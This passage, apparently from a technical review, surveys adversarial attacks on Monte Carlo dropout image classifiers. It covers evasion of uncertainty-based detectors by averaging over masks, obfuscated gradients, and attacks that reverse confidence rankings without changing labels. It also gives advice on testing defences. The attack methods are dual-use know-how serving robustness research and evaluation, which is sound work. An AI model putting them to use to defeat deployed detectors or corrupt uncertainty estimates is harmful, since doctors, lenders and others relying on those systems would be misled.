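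Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information gave a useful AUC, but even its best result, 0.728, would make a weak detector. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a detector with that AUC would catch about 22% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and about 7% at 1%. Against fast gradient attacks that changed the label, mutual information was no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.497 and 0.491.

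The entropy result of 0.071 means a randomly chosen attacked photograph had higher entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary one only 7% of the time. A successful attack makes the network confident in the wrong label, which lowers the entropy and so the maximum possible mutual information. Many ordinary photographs, by contrast, seem to have been ambiguous to the network, which gave them high entropy.

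Mutual information can still rank the images correctly, because it excludes uncertainty that all the passes share. Suppose every pass on an ambiguous clean photograph returns (0.8, 0.2), while on an attacked photograph half the passes return (0.99, 0.01) and half return (0.9, 0.1). Mutual information is then zero for the clean photograph and positive for the attacked one.

| Photograph | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
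|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.500 | 0 |
| Attacked | 0.213 | 0.022 |

A threshold on entropy would reject the clean photograph first, while a threshold on mutual information would reject the attacked one. However, the attacked photograph's mutual information is small and shrinks towards zero as the attack makes every pass more confident.

A defender could turn an AUC of 0.071 into one of 0.929 by reversing the rule and rejecting the most confident predictions. But this would work only against attackers who continue until the network is very confident. An attacker who stopped once the label changed would leave the entropy high, as Feinman and colleagues' shorter iterative attack probably did.

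The experiment also gave some evidence on whether the noise from dropout makes attacks harder. Smith and Gal wrote that dropout networks were more difficult to attack than ordinary ones, but their success rates suggest the opposite. At ε = 5, the basic iterative method changed the label of 90% of the photographs with dropout on and 76% with it off. Dropout also made this network less accurate on ordinary photographs. Smith and Gal did not recommend dropout as a convincing defence by itself, because they believed it underestimated uncertainty.

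### Errors behind the cats-and-dogs result

Feng and colleagues found three errors in the published code. When they corrected the errors and repeated the experiment, they no longer found evidence of detection.

The first error concerned batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network using their mean and variance. The network computes these from the current batch of images during training, but should use fixed values saved from training when it makes predictions. The code ran the model in training mode, which kept dropout on but also made batch normalisation use the current batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so an image's score could depend on which group it was in. The detector might have used differences between the groups that would not be available for a single image in practice.

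In another error, the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they covered a range of about 255. This removed most of the information and made the images nearly identical. The dropout passes gave similar predictions for them, so their mutual information was very low and the detector easily accepted them.

These images could raise the AUC even if the detector cannot tell attacked photographs from clean ones. Suppose they made up half of the ordinary group and every attacked photograph scored higher than all of them. Comparisons with these images, half of the total, would then all be correct, so the detector could reach an overall AUC of 0.728 with an AUC of only 0.456 on clean photographs, which is slightly worse than guessing.

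The remaining error, known as the double softmax, affected the attacks. Attack software for ordinary networks usually takes logits as input and applies the softmax when it computes the loss. A Monte Carlo dropout model applies the softmax on each pass and then averages, so it returns probabilities. If an evaluator passes these probabilities to the software as logits, the software applies the softmax a second time.

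The second softmax makes the prediction much flatter, because its inputs all lie between 0 and 1. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for one class becomes 0.23, and the probability of each other class rises from 0 to 0.085. The attacker's loss should grow without limit as the correct label becomes less likely, but it can vary only between 1.46 and 2.46. This weakens the gradient and can change its direction, so the attack may fail and make the network look more robust than it is. Computing the loss directly as minus the logarithm of the averaged probability of the correct label fixes the problem. Feng and colleagues found the same mistake in the code of every earlier study they re-examined.

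The double softmax was probably the least important of the three errors for cats and dogs. With two classes, it turns a probability p for the correct label into

1 / (1 + exp(1 − 2p))

which rises whenever p rises. The gradient of the loss therefore changes in length but keeps its direction. The attacks in this experiment used only the sign of each step, so they should have taken the same steps with or without the error, unless the gradients became too small for the computer to represent.

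After the corrections, Feng and colleagues ran the ten-step attack that Smith and Gal had intended, which targeted only the label. Accuracy stayed level or fell as the detector rejected more images, so rejecting uncertain images was no better than rejecting images at random. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues published curves of selective accuracy but no corrected AUC, so the figure of 0.728 has no direct replacement.

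### Detection claims from 2025

Researchers still propose using dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. Three studies from 2025 reported that this uncertainty rose under attack, but none tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to keep the uncertainty low.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They used one dropout layer with a rate of 0.1 and 100 forward passes. The uncertainty for one clean picture of a grenade was 0.222. Standard PGD attacks raised it to 2.454 with ε = 0.02 and to 5.614 with ε = 0.03. Fast gradient attacks raised it much less, to between 0.278 and 0.555. All these attacks changed the predicted label.

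These figures describe a single picture, and Lekhak and colleagues did not set a threshold or report an AUC. A harmless noisy picture, which the network classified correctly, had an uncertainty of 0.839, so any threshold low enough to catch the fast gradient attacks would have rejected it too. The PGD values are also too large to be variances of probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.25. If they are variances of the logits, high confidence does not keep them small, and part of the increase may reflect larger logits. Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and warn that other attacks may not raise uncertainty in the same way.

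In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025) tested a network that recognises facial attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 23.7% under the fast gradient method, 0.5% under the basic iterative method and zero under PGD. They describe dropout uncertainty as a reliable warning sign, but say only that it was "stable" on clean photographs and showed a "sharp rise" under attack. Without numbers, readers cannot tell how many attacked photographs an uncertainty threshold would catch. Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 72% and 76%.

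*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) uses dropout to detect attacks on LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. The network divides the area around a vehicle into a grid and predicts which cells the sensor can see. An attacker adds up to 150 false points to the sensor's data. The detector measures the standard deviation of each cell's predictions across dropout passes and flags cells where it is too high.

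A network trained only on clean data made poor maps under this attack, but its uncertainty was visibly higher. Hallyburton and colleagues show this in example maps but report no detection rate or AUC. The attacker in these examples scattered the false points across the area without using the network's gradient, so the test is closer to detecting unfamiliar inputs than adversarial examples. Hallyburton and colleagues explain that an adaptive attacker could get past simple filters for suspicious points, but they did not try such an attack on the dropout detector.

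Training on data with false points did more to protect the maps. On simulated driving scenes with such points, networks trained this way classified 97% of the cells correctly without Monte Carlo dropout and 96% with it.

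## Attacks that average over the dropout masks

When dropout stays on at prediction time, the gradient an attacker follows differs from pass to pass, so some defences rely on this noise. In 2018 two groups reported large gains in robustness from random masks. Later attacks removed those gains, mostly by searching for changes to the input that work under many masks at once. The same kind of search also gets past detectors based on disagreement between passes.

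### Why random masks seem to help

Suppose a classifier has two equally likely masks, A and B, and labels an image correctly under each as long as a margin stays above zero. An attacker can raise one pixel by a and another by b, and the margins become

margin under A = 1 − 3a

margin under B = 1 − 3b

The gradient under mask A contains no information about the second pixel. An attacker who uses only that gradient might raise the first pixel by 0.34, which lowers the margin under A to just below zero but leaves the margin under B at 1. If the defender draws a new mask for every prediction, the altered image is misclassified only half the time.

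An attacker who considers both masks can raise both pixels by 0.34 and fool the classifier every time. The L∞ distance is still 0.34, but the L2 distance rises from 0.34 to 0.48. The masks make the attack require a larger L2 change and more computation, but they don't prevent it. They would prevent it only if fooling the classifier under one mask required changes that made it harder to fool under another. A dropout network's masks all act on the same weights, so the thinned networks probably share many weaknesses.

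### Early results with random masks

In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) kept dropout on at prediction in one layer near the output. Each prediction used a single random mask, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages many passes. They chose the training dropout rate that gave the best accuracy, then raised the rate used at prediction as far as they could without exceeding a set loss of accuracy.

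On MNIST, with dropout rates of 0.3 in training and 0.5 at prediction, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 100% to 13.89%, while accuracy fell by 0.8%. On CIFAR-10, with both rates at 0.7, the attack's success rate fell to 43.33%. Wang and colleagues attributed the attack's lower success to the variance of the gradients. They sampled gradients repeatedly for one CIFAR-10 image and found that the values spread out more as the dropout rate rose, which should make it harder for gradient descent to find an adversarial example.

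Their attacker knew the weights and both dropout rates, but computed gradients from randomly thinned networks, as in dropout training, without averaging over many of them at each step. The choice of attack may also have made the defence look stronger than it was. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so unless the attacker sets a large margin κ, the image ends up just past the decision boundary for the masks sampled so far. A new mask can easily shift the boundary enough to undo the attack. This would explain why a dropout rate of only 0.1 at prediction cut the attack's success on MNIST to 24.66%.

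Earlier that year, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, had proposed a version of dropout that favours units with large outputs. For a layer with outputs hⱼ, the method makes r random draws, with replacement, and the chance of drawing unit j each time is

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

The method keeps every unit drawn at least once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and divides the unit's output by that probability. If four units output 4, 3, 2 and 1 and r is 4, it keeps the unit with the largest output 87% of the time and the one with the smallest 34%. Because it usually keeps the largest outputs, the method works on networks trained without dropout.

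Dhillon and colleagues tested random pruning on CIFAR-10 with an iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 31.0%. With pruning, accuracy was 76.7%, even though the attacker averaged gradients over ten random prunings at each step. But when they generated the adversarial images on the ordinary network and tested them on the pruned one, accuracy was only 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defence therefore did more damage than one who took it into account, which suggests that the attack that averaged gradients was not working properly. They blamed the noise and the amount of computation involved in attacking the pruned network.

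Dhillon and colleagues also tried ordinary dropout and found that it added little or no robustness. They suspected that dropout training teaches a network to respond similarly under every mask. The finding seems to contradict the results for defensive dropout, but the two groups used different networks and attacks, and Dhillon and colleagues' attacker averaged over sampled masks.

### Fooling every mask at once

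Carlini and Wagner had already attacked a dropout defence in 2017, when they tested the dropout half of Feinman and colleagues' detector. Their version of its score, U(x), is the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes. They used 30 passes and rejected any input with U above 0.02. This limit is so strict that a single pass can cause a rejection. If 29 passes assign probability 1 to one label and the other pass assigns probability 1 to a different label, U is 0.064.

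The detector caught 96% of fast gradient and saliency map attacks on MNIST and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. When attackers unaware of it used the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the detector caught 75% of the altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it by treating "adversarial" as an extra class, with the logit

(1 + U(x) − 0.02) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

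where Zᵢ(x) is the logit of ordinary class i. When U is above the threshold, this exceeds every other logit (provided the largest is positive), so an image that the combined classifier assigns to the target class has also passed the detector. They had broken other detectors in this way, but this one still caught 60% of the images. The value of U depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, while logits vary much less, so no single value of the attack's balancing constant c worked well.

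They then stopped using U in the attack. Instead, they drew K masks and kept them fixed, which gave K ordinary networks without any randomness, and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σₖ fₖ(x′)

where fₖ is the usual Carlini–Wagner loss for the network with mask k. Each fₖ stops falling once the target label leads by the margin κ, so the attack then concentrates on masks it has not yet fooled. If K is large enough, an image that fools all the fixed networks will probably also fool the network under masks the attacker never sampled. The passes then agree on the wrong label, and U is low even though the attacker never computed it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

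The attack had to change images more than it did for an undefended network. On MNIST the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, where people begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If these range from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over them, a distance of 1.1 changes each value by about 0.02, or 5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

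The attack also transferred to networks whose weights the attacker did not have. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different parts of the MNIST training data, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. The images fooled the second network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the average distance rose by a further 15%, to 4.23. An image that works under unknown masks cannot rely on the details of one thinned network, so it is more likely to work on a network with different weights.

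Carlini and Wagner counted this in dropout's favour, because an attacker with full knowledge had to change an image almost as much as one without the weights. Of the ten detectors they tested, this was the only one they did not consider completely broken, and they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They thought it might detect attacks if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples transferring between networks. They based their verdict on how much an attacker has to change the image, since the detector missed nearly all the images made to evade it.

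### Averaging the gradient

A more general method comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which aimed to make adversarial examples that keep working when the viewing angle changes. The method, expectation over transformation, draws new random transformations at each step and follows the average gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against classifiers that are themselves random. For a dropout network with mask z, it relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

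∇ₓ E_z[ f_z(x) ] = E_z[ ∇ₓ f_z(x) ]

Here E_z is the average over all masks and f_z is the network's output under mask z. The attacker estimates the right-hand side with K sampled masks, and the noise in the estimate shrinks as 1/√K.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel follows a bell curve across masks, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so with one mask per step it moves the pixel in the right direction about 63% of the time. Averaging the gradient over ten masks per step raises this to about 85%, and averaging over 100 makes the right direction almost certain.

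Even the one-mask attack makes progress if it takes enough steps. In 40 steps it would move the pixel in the right direction about 25 times and in the wrong one about 15 times, leaving it about ten steps closer to where the attacker wants it. Random masks mostly slow an iterative attack rather than stop it. Athalye and colleagues argue that this delay shouldn't count as robustness, because a defence is no stronger if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

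### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that leave gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. The cause can be randomness, operations with no usable derivative, or very deep computations in which the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

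They also listed results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack made without the model's gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.
- Raising the perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%.

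Stochastic activation pruning had shown a similar symptom: adversarial images made on the ordinary network worked better than those made on the pruned one. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with gradients averaged over ten random prunings per step. They reported that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

That result depended on a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's version of the defence made each prediction from a single pass, whereas the original averaged many. This lowered accuracy, and to restore it he doubled the number of draws, r, so the network dropped fewer units and the defence was weaker. With the correct number of draws and predictions averaged over 100 passes, the attack produced the attacker's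 chosen label on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps.

Images made on the ordinary network did better, succeeding 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore combined the two approaches, running the image through the pruned network but computing the gradient as though pruning were off. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion about the defence was right, but averaging over ten samples was not enough to establish it. Dhillon and Carlini also warn that an attack using a substitute gradient often works worse than one using the true gradient, so an evaluator should try both.

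*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shares several authors with the defensive dropout paper and retested that defense a year later, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacker reached the chosen wrong label every time against dropout, stochastic activation pruning and random noise added inside the network. Averaging over ten masks helped only slightly, because PGD with one mask per step was already very effective. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, which stops near the decision boundary, PGD uses its whole budget. Switching dropout off while making the adversarial images worked about as well as averaging and took a tenth of the gradient computations.

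These results also weaken the explanation based on gradient variance. Across several budgets, PGD failed on 29.2% of attempts against the undefended network. A dropout rate of 0.7 at prediction raised that share only to 32.6%, even though it made the gradients far more variable than a rate of 0.1 did. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 79.2% to 76.0%.

According to the 2019 study, dropout is weak because all its variants come from one underlying network, which the attacker can use as a guide. But networks trained from different random starting weights had adversarial examples in different places. The researchers' defence therefore switches at random between separately trained versions of part of the network. In their tests it reduced PGD's success to 51.1%, so randomness may help more when the alternatives have less in common.

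### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

An attacker who averages over masks can average the predictions and then compute the loss, or compute a loss for each pass and average those. If pₖ is the probability of the correct label on pass k, the two objectives are

loss of the average = −log [ (1/K) Σₖ pₖ ]

average of the losses = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

Monte Carlo dropout classifies by the average prediction, so using the loss of that average as the objective matches what the attacker wants to change. Feng and colleagues recommend this objective and describe the average of the losses as a weaker attack for the usual convex loss functions.

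A two-class example shows why. Suppose the correct label has probability pₖ = 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 in three passes. The average is 0.603, so the classifier is still right. If the attack uses the average of the losses, the size of its gradient for each pass's logits is proportional to 1 − pₖ, or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.99. The attack then works mostly on the pass that is already wrong, although driving that pass's probability to zero would lower the average only to 0.600. If it uses the loss of the average, the gradient is proportional to pₖ(1 − pₖ), or 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and the attack works mostly on the two passes that keep the classifier right.

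Carlini and Wagner's attack on the detector also added up a separate loss for each mask, but it avoided this problem because each loss stops falling once the network with that mask misclassifies the input by a sufficient margin. Their attack also had to evade a detector that measures disagreement, so nearly every forward pass had to give the same wrong answer, whereas changing the label only requires changing the average prediction.

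### Dropout networks under averaged attacks

Feng and colleagues attacked dropout networks with 40 steps of PGD on the loss of the average, using ten masks per step. The networks had a dropout rate of 0.1 after every activation function and averaged 100 passes for each prediction. The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table compares the dropout networks' accuracy with that of ordinary networks of the same design.

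| Dataset and network | Dropout, clean images | Dropout, fast gradient | Dropout, PGD | Ordinary network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 1.10% |
| FashionMNIST, small convolutional network | 93.04% | 18.45% | 5.37% | 8.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% | 4.74% |

Dropout gave no protection against PGD on any of the three datasets, and the networks' accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, where accuracy depended heavily on the training settings, and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks in general. They did not tune the attacks to bring accuracy to zero, but believe this is possible.

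In the 2019 tests, PGD succeeded every time at a budget of 8/255, even with dropout rates as high as 0.7, so its success doesn't depend on a low dropout rate. A rate of 0.1 arguably adds little noise, and averaging 100 passes removes most of it, so the attacker faces an almost fixed classifier.

To detect attacks, Feng and colleagues rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy first, because they found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty. They tested plain PGD, which tries only to change the predicted label, and a two-stage attack called PGD+. PGD+ takes 40 PGD steps to change the predicted label, then another 40 to lower the network's uncertainty while keeping the image within the perturbation budget around the original. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label, because the first stage uses the network's own prediction instead. They chose this design after finding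 it stronger than 80 steps against accuracy alone or against a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

The table gives the dropout networks' average selective accuracy, on which random rejection scores 50%.

| Dataset | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 19.7% |

All six results are well below 50%, so the detector did worse than chance. The attacked images usually had lower entropy than the clean ones, so a defender who rejected the most uncertain images would have rejected mostly clean ones. Plain PGD caused most of this effect, by making the network confident in the wrong label without targeting the uncertainty. The extra stage helped the attacker on two datasets but not on MNIST, possibly because it made the network more confident in the correct label on the few digits where the first stage had failed.

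Feng and colleagues also ran a stronger attack on Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs network. When they ran 40 steps of PGD, the gradients shrank, a sign that the attack might be stalling. They therefore made adversarial images with dropout off, then turned dropout on and took 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the attack also misled the detector. As with stochastic activation pruning, the network without its random component was a good starting point for the attack.

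### How to test a randomised defence

Feng and colleagues drew up advice for anyone testing a Bayesian network, based on the errors they had found in earlier studies:

- Attack the loss of the average prediction, not the average of the losses.
- Check that the attack software does not apply the softmax a second time.
- Keep dropout on, but fix the batch normalisation layers at the values saved from training.
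- Watch the gradients during the attack. If they fall to zero, the attack has a numerical problem.
- Raise the budget to see whether the model can be broken at all. If it breaks, check for obfuscated gradients. If it doesn't, attack fixed networks drawn from the approximate posterior.
- If PGD fails, try AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks.
- Design the attack for the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, target the uncertainty as well as the label.

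Carlini and Wagner add that tests of a detector should include datasets other than MNIST and report the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, several of the detectors they examined were much weaker or failed entirely.

The advice does not specify how many masks to sample. Feng and colleagues found that ten were enough for their dropout networks, but other random defences need more. *DRIFT* (2025) reports the accuracy of its own randomised defence when the attacker averaged over 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples accounted for 6.3 points of that drop, so even 20 may not have been enough to find the defence's true accuracy.

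*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a randomised defence that still classified 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The evaluation was more thorough than those of 2018, with five restarts, a version of AutoAttack for random defences, and images transferred from another network. But PGD averaged over only five samples per step, the weakest setting in the *DRIFT* comparison. The accuracy might stay as high with more samples, since the number needed varies between defences, but a test with 20 or more would be better evidence.

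Averaging also works for attackers who cannot compute gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only a classifier's output scores and sends each altered image several times to average out the noise. This attacker succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and 70% against two others. Averaging ten answers at each of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 queries per image. A service could make this attack harder by limiting queries, but much of the protection would then come from the limit rather than the randomness.

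Current work on robustness treats these attacks as a known limit of randomisation. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) lists Monte Carlo dropout among the randomised defences and notes that attackers can recover usable gradients by averaging. Its own defence uses random hardware errors during training but keeps predictions deterministic, so it does not rely on noise to hide the gradient. Training with ordinary dropout did not bring a similar benefit in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which compared network intrusion detectors trained with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5 and found no significant difference in how often gradient-based attacks succeeded.

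## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate itself

The attackers in the previous section lowered the uncertainty only to get a wrong label past a detector. Other attackers target the uncertainty itself, because people and programs often act on it. A hospital may show a doctor only the scans its network is uncertain about, and a lender may approve only the applicants its network is most confident about. By changing the uncertainty, an attacker can change these decisions without changing any label.

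### Overconfidence and underconfidence

An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty so that a system accepts an input it should have rejected. An underconfidence attack raises it so that the system discards good predictions or sends them to human reviewers. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, write both as a search for a perturbation δ within the budget ε:

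overconfidence: minimise U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

underconfidence: maximise U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here U is whichever uncertainty measure the system uses. With Monte Carlo dropout, the attacker estimates it from several passes at each step.

Ledda and colleagues give one example of an attack that lowers the uncertainty and one of an attack that raises it. Police might use a program that counts the people in a crowd and reports a confidence interval, which should widen in bad light or weather. If an attacker keeps the interval narrow, officers may trust a count that is far too low. In a hospital, an attacker might raise the uncertainty to waste doctors' time. Suppose doctors normally review the 50 scans out of 1,000 that exceed an uncertainty threshold. If an attacker pushes half of the other scans over the threshold, the doctors have 525 to review.

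Success is harder to define for these attacks than for attacks on labels, because an input has no correct uncertainty to compare with. Ledda and colleagues use a statistical standard. Uncertainty should be higher where the network is more likely to be wrong, and an attack succeeds if it breaks this relationship. Halving the uncertainty of every input would not count as a success, because the ranking stays the same, but it could still get many bad inputs past a fixed threshold.

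### Reversing the ranking without changing a label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack the ranking directly. Their method lowers the network's confidence in its correct predictions and raises its confidence in its wrong ones. If κ(x) is the confidence in the predicted label, the altered image is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ κ(x)) if the prediction is correct

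x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ κ(x)) if the prediction is wrong

If the label has changed, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if no step size works. This keeps the network's accuracy the same, so a company that monitors only accuracy won't detect the attack.

These attacks need much smaller changes than ordinary attacks do because the image doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. They can also succeed partially, since moving even one wrong prediction above a correct one makes the ranking worse.

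Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. They accept predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and record the error rate among the accepted predictions after each one. The AURC is the average of these error rates multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better. Suppose a network makes four predictions and is least confident about the only wrong one. The error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, so the AURC is 62.5. If the wrong prediction becomes the most confident, the error rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the AURC rises to 521, although the accuracy is still 75%.

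Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two image classifiers that used Monte Carlo dropout, MobileNetV2 and VGG16, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured uncertainty as the predictive entropy over 10 or 30 passes. The attacker knew the weights and either followed the gradient of that entropy or switched dropout off and followed the gradient of the ordinary softmax score. The table gives the AURC from their supplement, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

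| Network and passes | No attack | ε = 0.0005, dropout off | ε = 0.0005, dropout on | ε = 0.005, dropout off | ε = 0.005, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, 30 | 94.7 | 343.2 | 323.1 | 622.9 | 587.6 |
| MobileNetV2, 10 | 95.0 | 342.7 | 321.9 | 625.6 | 587.9 |
| VGG16, 30 | 86.0 | 333.7 | 312.8 | 502.9 | 433.9 |
| VGG16, 10 | 86.8 | 332.8 | 308.4 | 408.0 | 521.2 |

MobileNetV2's accuracy stayed between 71.6% and 71.9% throughout, varying slightly because of the random masks. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 44, a random one about 283 and the worst possible one about 640. The smaller budget in the table therefore made dropout uncertainty less useful than a random ranking, and the larger one almost completely reversed the ranking.

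The changes were extremely small. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness for each colour, and a budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one level. Even at ε = 0.005, the halving rule brought the average change for MobileNetV2 down to about half a level. Saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round away much of such a change, so these results apply best to an attacker who can alter the pixel values just before they enter the network.

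Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that switching dropout off usually makes the attack stronger, and suggest that the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. Most of their results show a stronger attack with dropout off, but at the larger budget the attack on VGG16 with 10 passes did more damage with dropout on. They also write that extra passes weaken the attack on entropy, but the table shows this clearly only for VGG16 at the larger budget.

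Measuring epistemic uncertainty instead did not help. When the networks used the variance of the class probabilities over 10 passes as their uncertainty estimate, the attack with dropout off raised MobileNetV2's AURC from 120.4 to 624.3. An attack on the variance itself raised the AURC to 453.2. A budget ten times larger raised the AURC less in both cases, probably because a single large step can overshoot.

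An attacker without the target's weights can compute gradients on other networks. Galil and El-Yaniv did this with ten ResNet50 networks and queried the target only for its labels. With 30 dropout passes, MobileNetV2's AURC rose to 212.6 at ε = 0.005 and 275.2 at ε = 0.05, which is close to a random ranking. Without dropout, it rose to 236.9 and 317.8, so dropout gave slight protection against this weaker attacker.

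The main practical obstacle is that the attacker must know which predictions are correct. An attacker with a more accurate model could use it to make good guesses. Some attackers would not need the true labels. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the network's confidence whenever it predicted that an applicant would repay, and lower it whenever it predicted a default.

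### Making the passes agree

Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks, and compared several ways of lowering the uncertainty. The most obvious is to minimise the softmax variance V(x + δ) directly. Their stabilising attack instead makes the network more confident in the label ĉ that it already predicts:

minimise −log p̄(ĉ)

Here p̄(ĉ) is that label's average probability on the altered image. Raising it also reduces disagreement between passes, because they can't differ much when their average is close to 1.

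The experiments used ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout after every convolutional and linear layer. Each attack ran 150 steps of PGD with 30 passes per step. Neither attack reduced accuracy, but the stabilising attack lowered both the entropy and the variance of the dropout networks more than the variance attack did. This agrees with Galil and El-Yaniv's finding that an attacker often does better by targeting the prediction than the spread.

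Attacks that aimed for a wrong label first raised the uncertainty and then lowered it, as in Feinman and colleagues' tests. Ledda and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell steadily when the attack saved the least uncertain image instead of the first one that fooled the classifier.

Ledda and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles of five separately trained networks and with deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which uses a single pass and measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, variance fell to around 0.000001 for the ensembles and around 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. They concluded that dropout tended to be the most robust method they tested and that ensembles were, surprisingly, the least robust. But a variance of 0.0001 is a standard deviation of only 0.01, which most users would read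 as near-certainty.

Part of dropout's advantage may come from the attack being harder to carry out. An attacker can compute the exact gradient for five fixed networks, but only a noisy estimate for a dropout network. Ledda and colleagues did not report whether using more than 30 passes per step would have removed the advantage.

Ensembles looked better in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, although the comparison was with single networks rather than with dropout. At ε = 0.0005, the AURC rose from 69.9 to 269 for a single ResNet50 and from 63 to 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005, most of the ensemble's advantage was gone, with an AURC of 555.4 for the single network and 510.5 for the ensemble. Ledda and colleagues used budgets that were nearly all larger than 0.005, and their attack took many steps instead of one, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

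Ledda and colleagues also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. They added dropout to a network already trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and allowed changes of up to 2/255. On clean images, uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and where the network had missed an object, so it helped locate the network's mistakes.

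Minimising the variance lowered the uncertainty overall but left much of it along the edges. Ledda and colleagues suggest that the network has to switch abruptly from one label to another there. They therefore designed an attack that pushes every pixel towards a single class c, usually the background:

minimise −Σ_ω log p_ω(c)

where p_ω(c) is the probability of class c at pixel ω. With no edges left in the predicted map, both the entropy and the variance fell across the image. Unlike the stabilising attack, this one also changes the labels, since it removes objects from the map. In a tumour scan, the equivalent would be an empty map with no warning attached. Pushing the pixels towards a wrong class without choosing the most common one did not lower the uncertainty as much. Ledda and colleagues illustrate these results with two photographs and call them preliminary.

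### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

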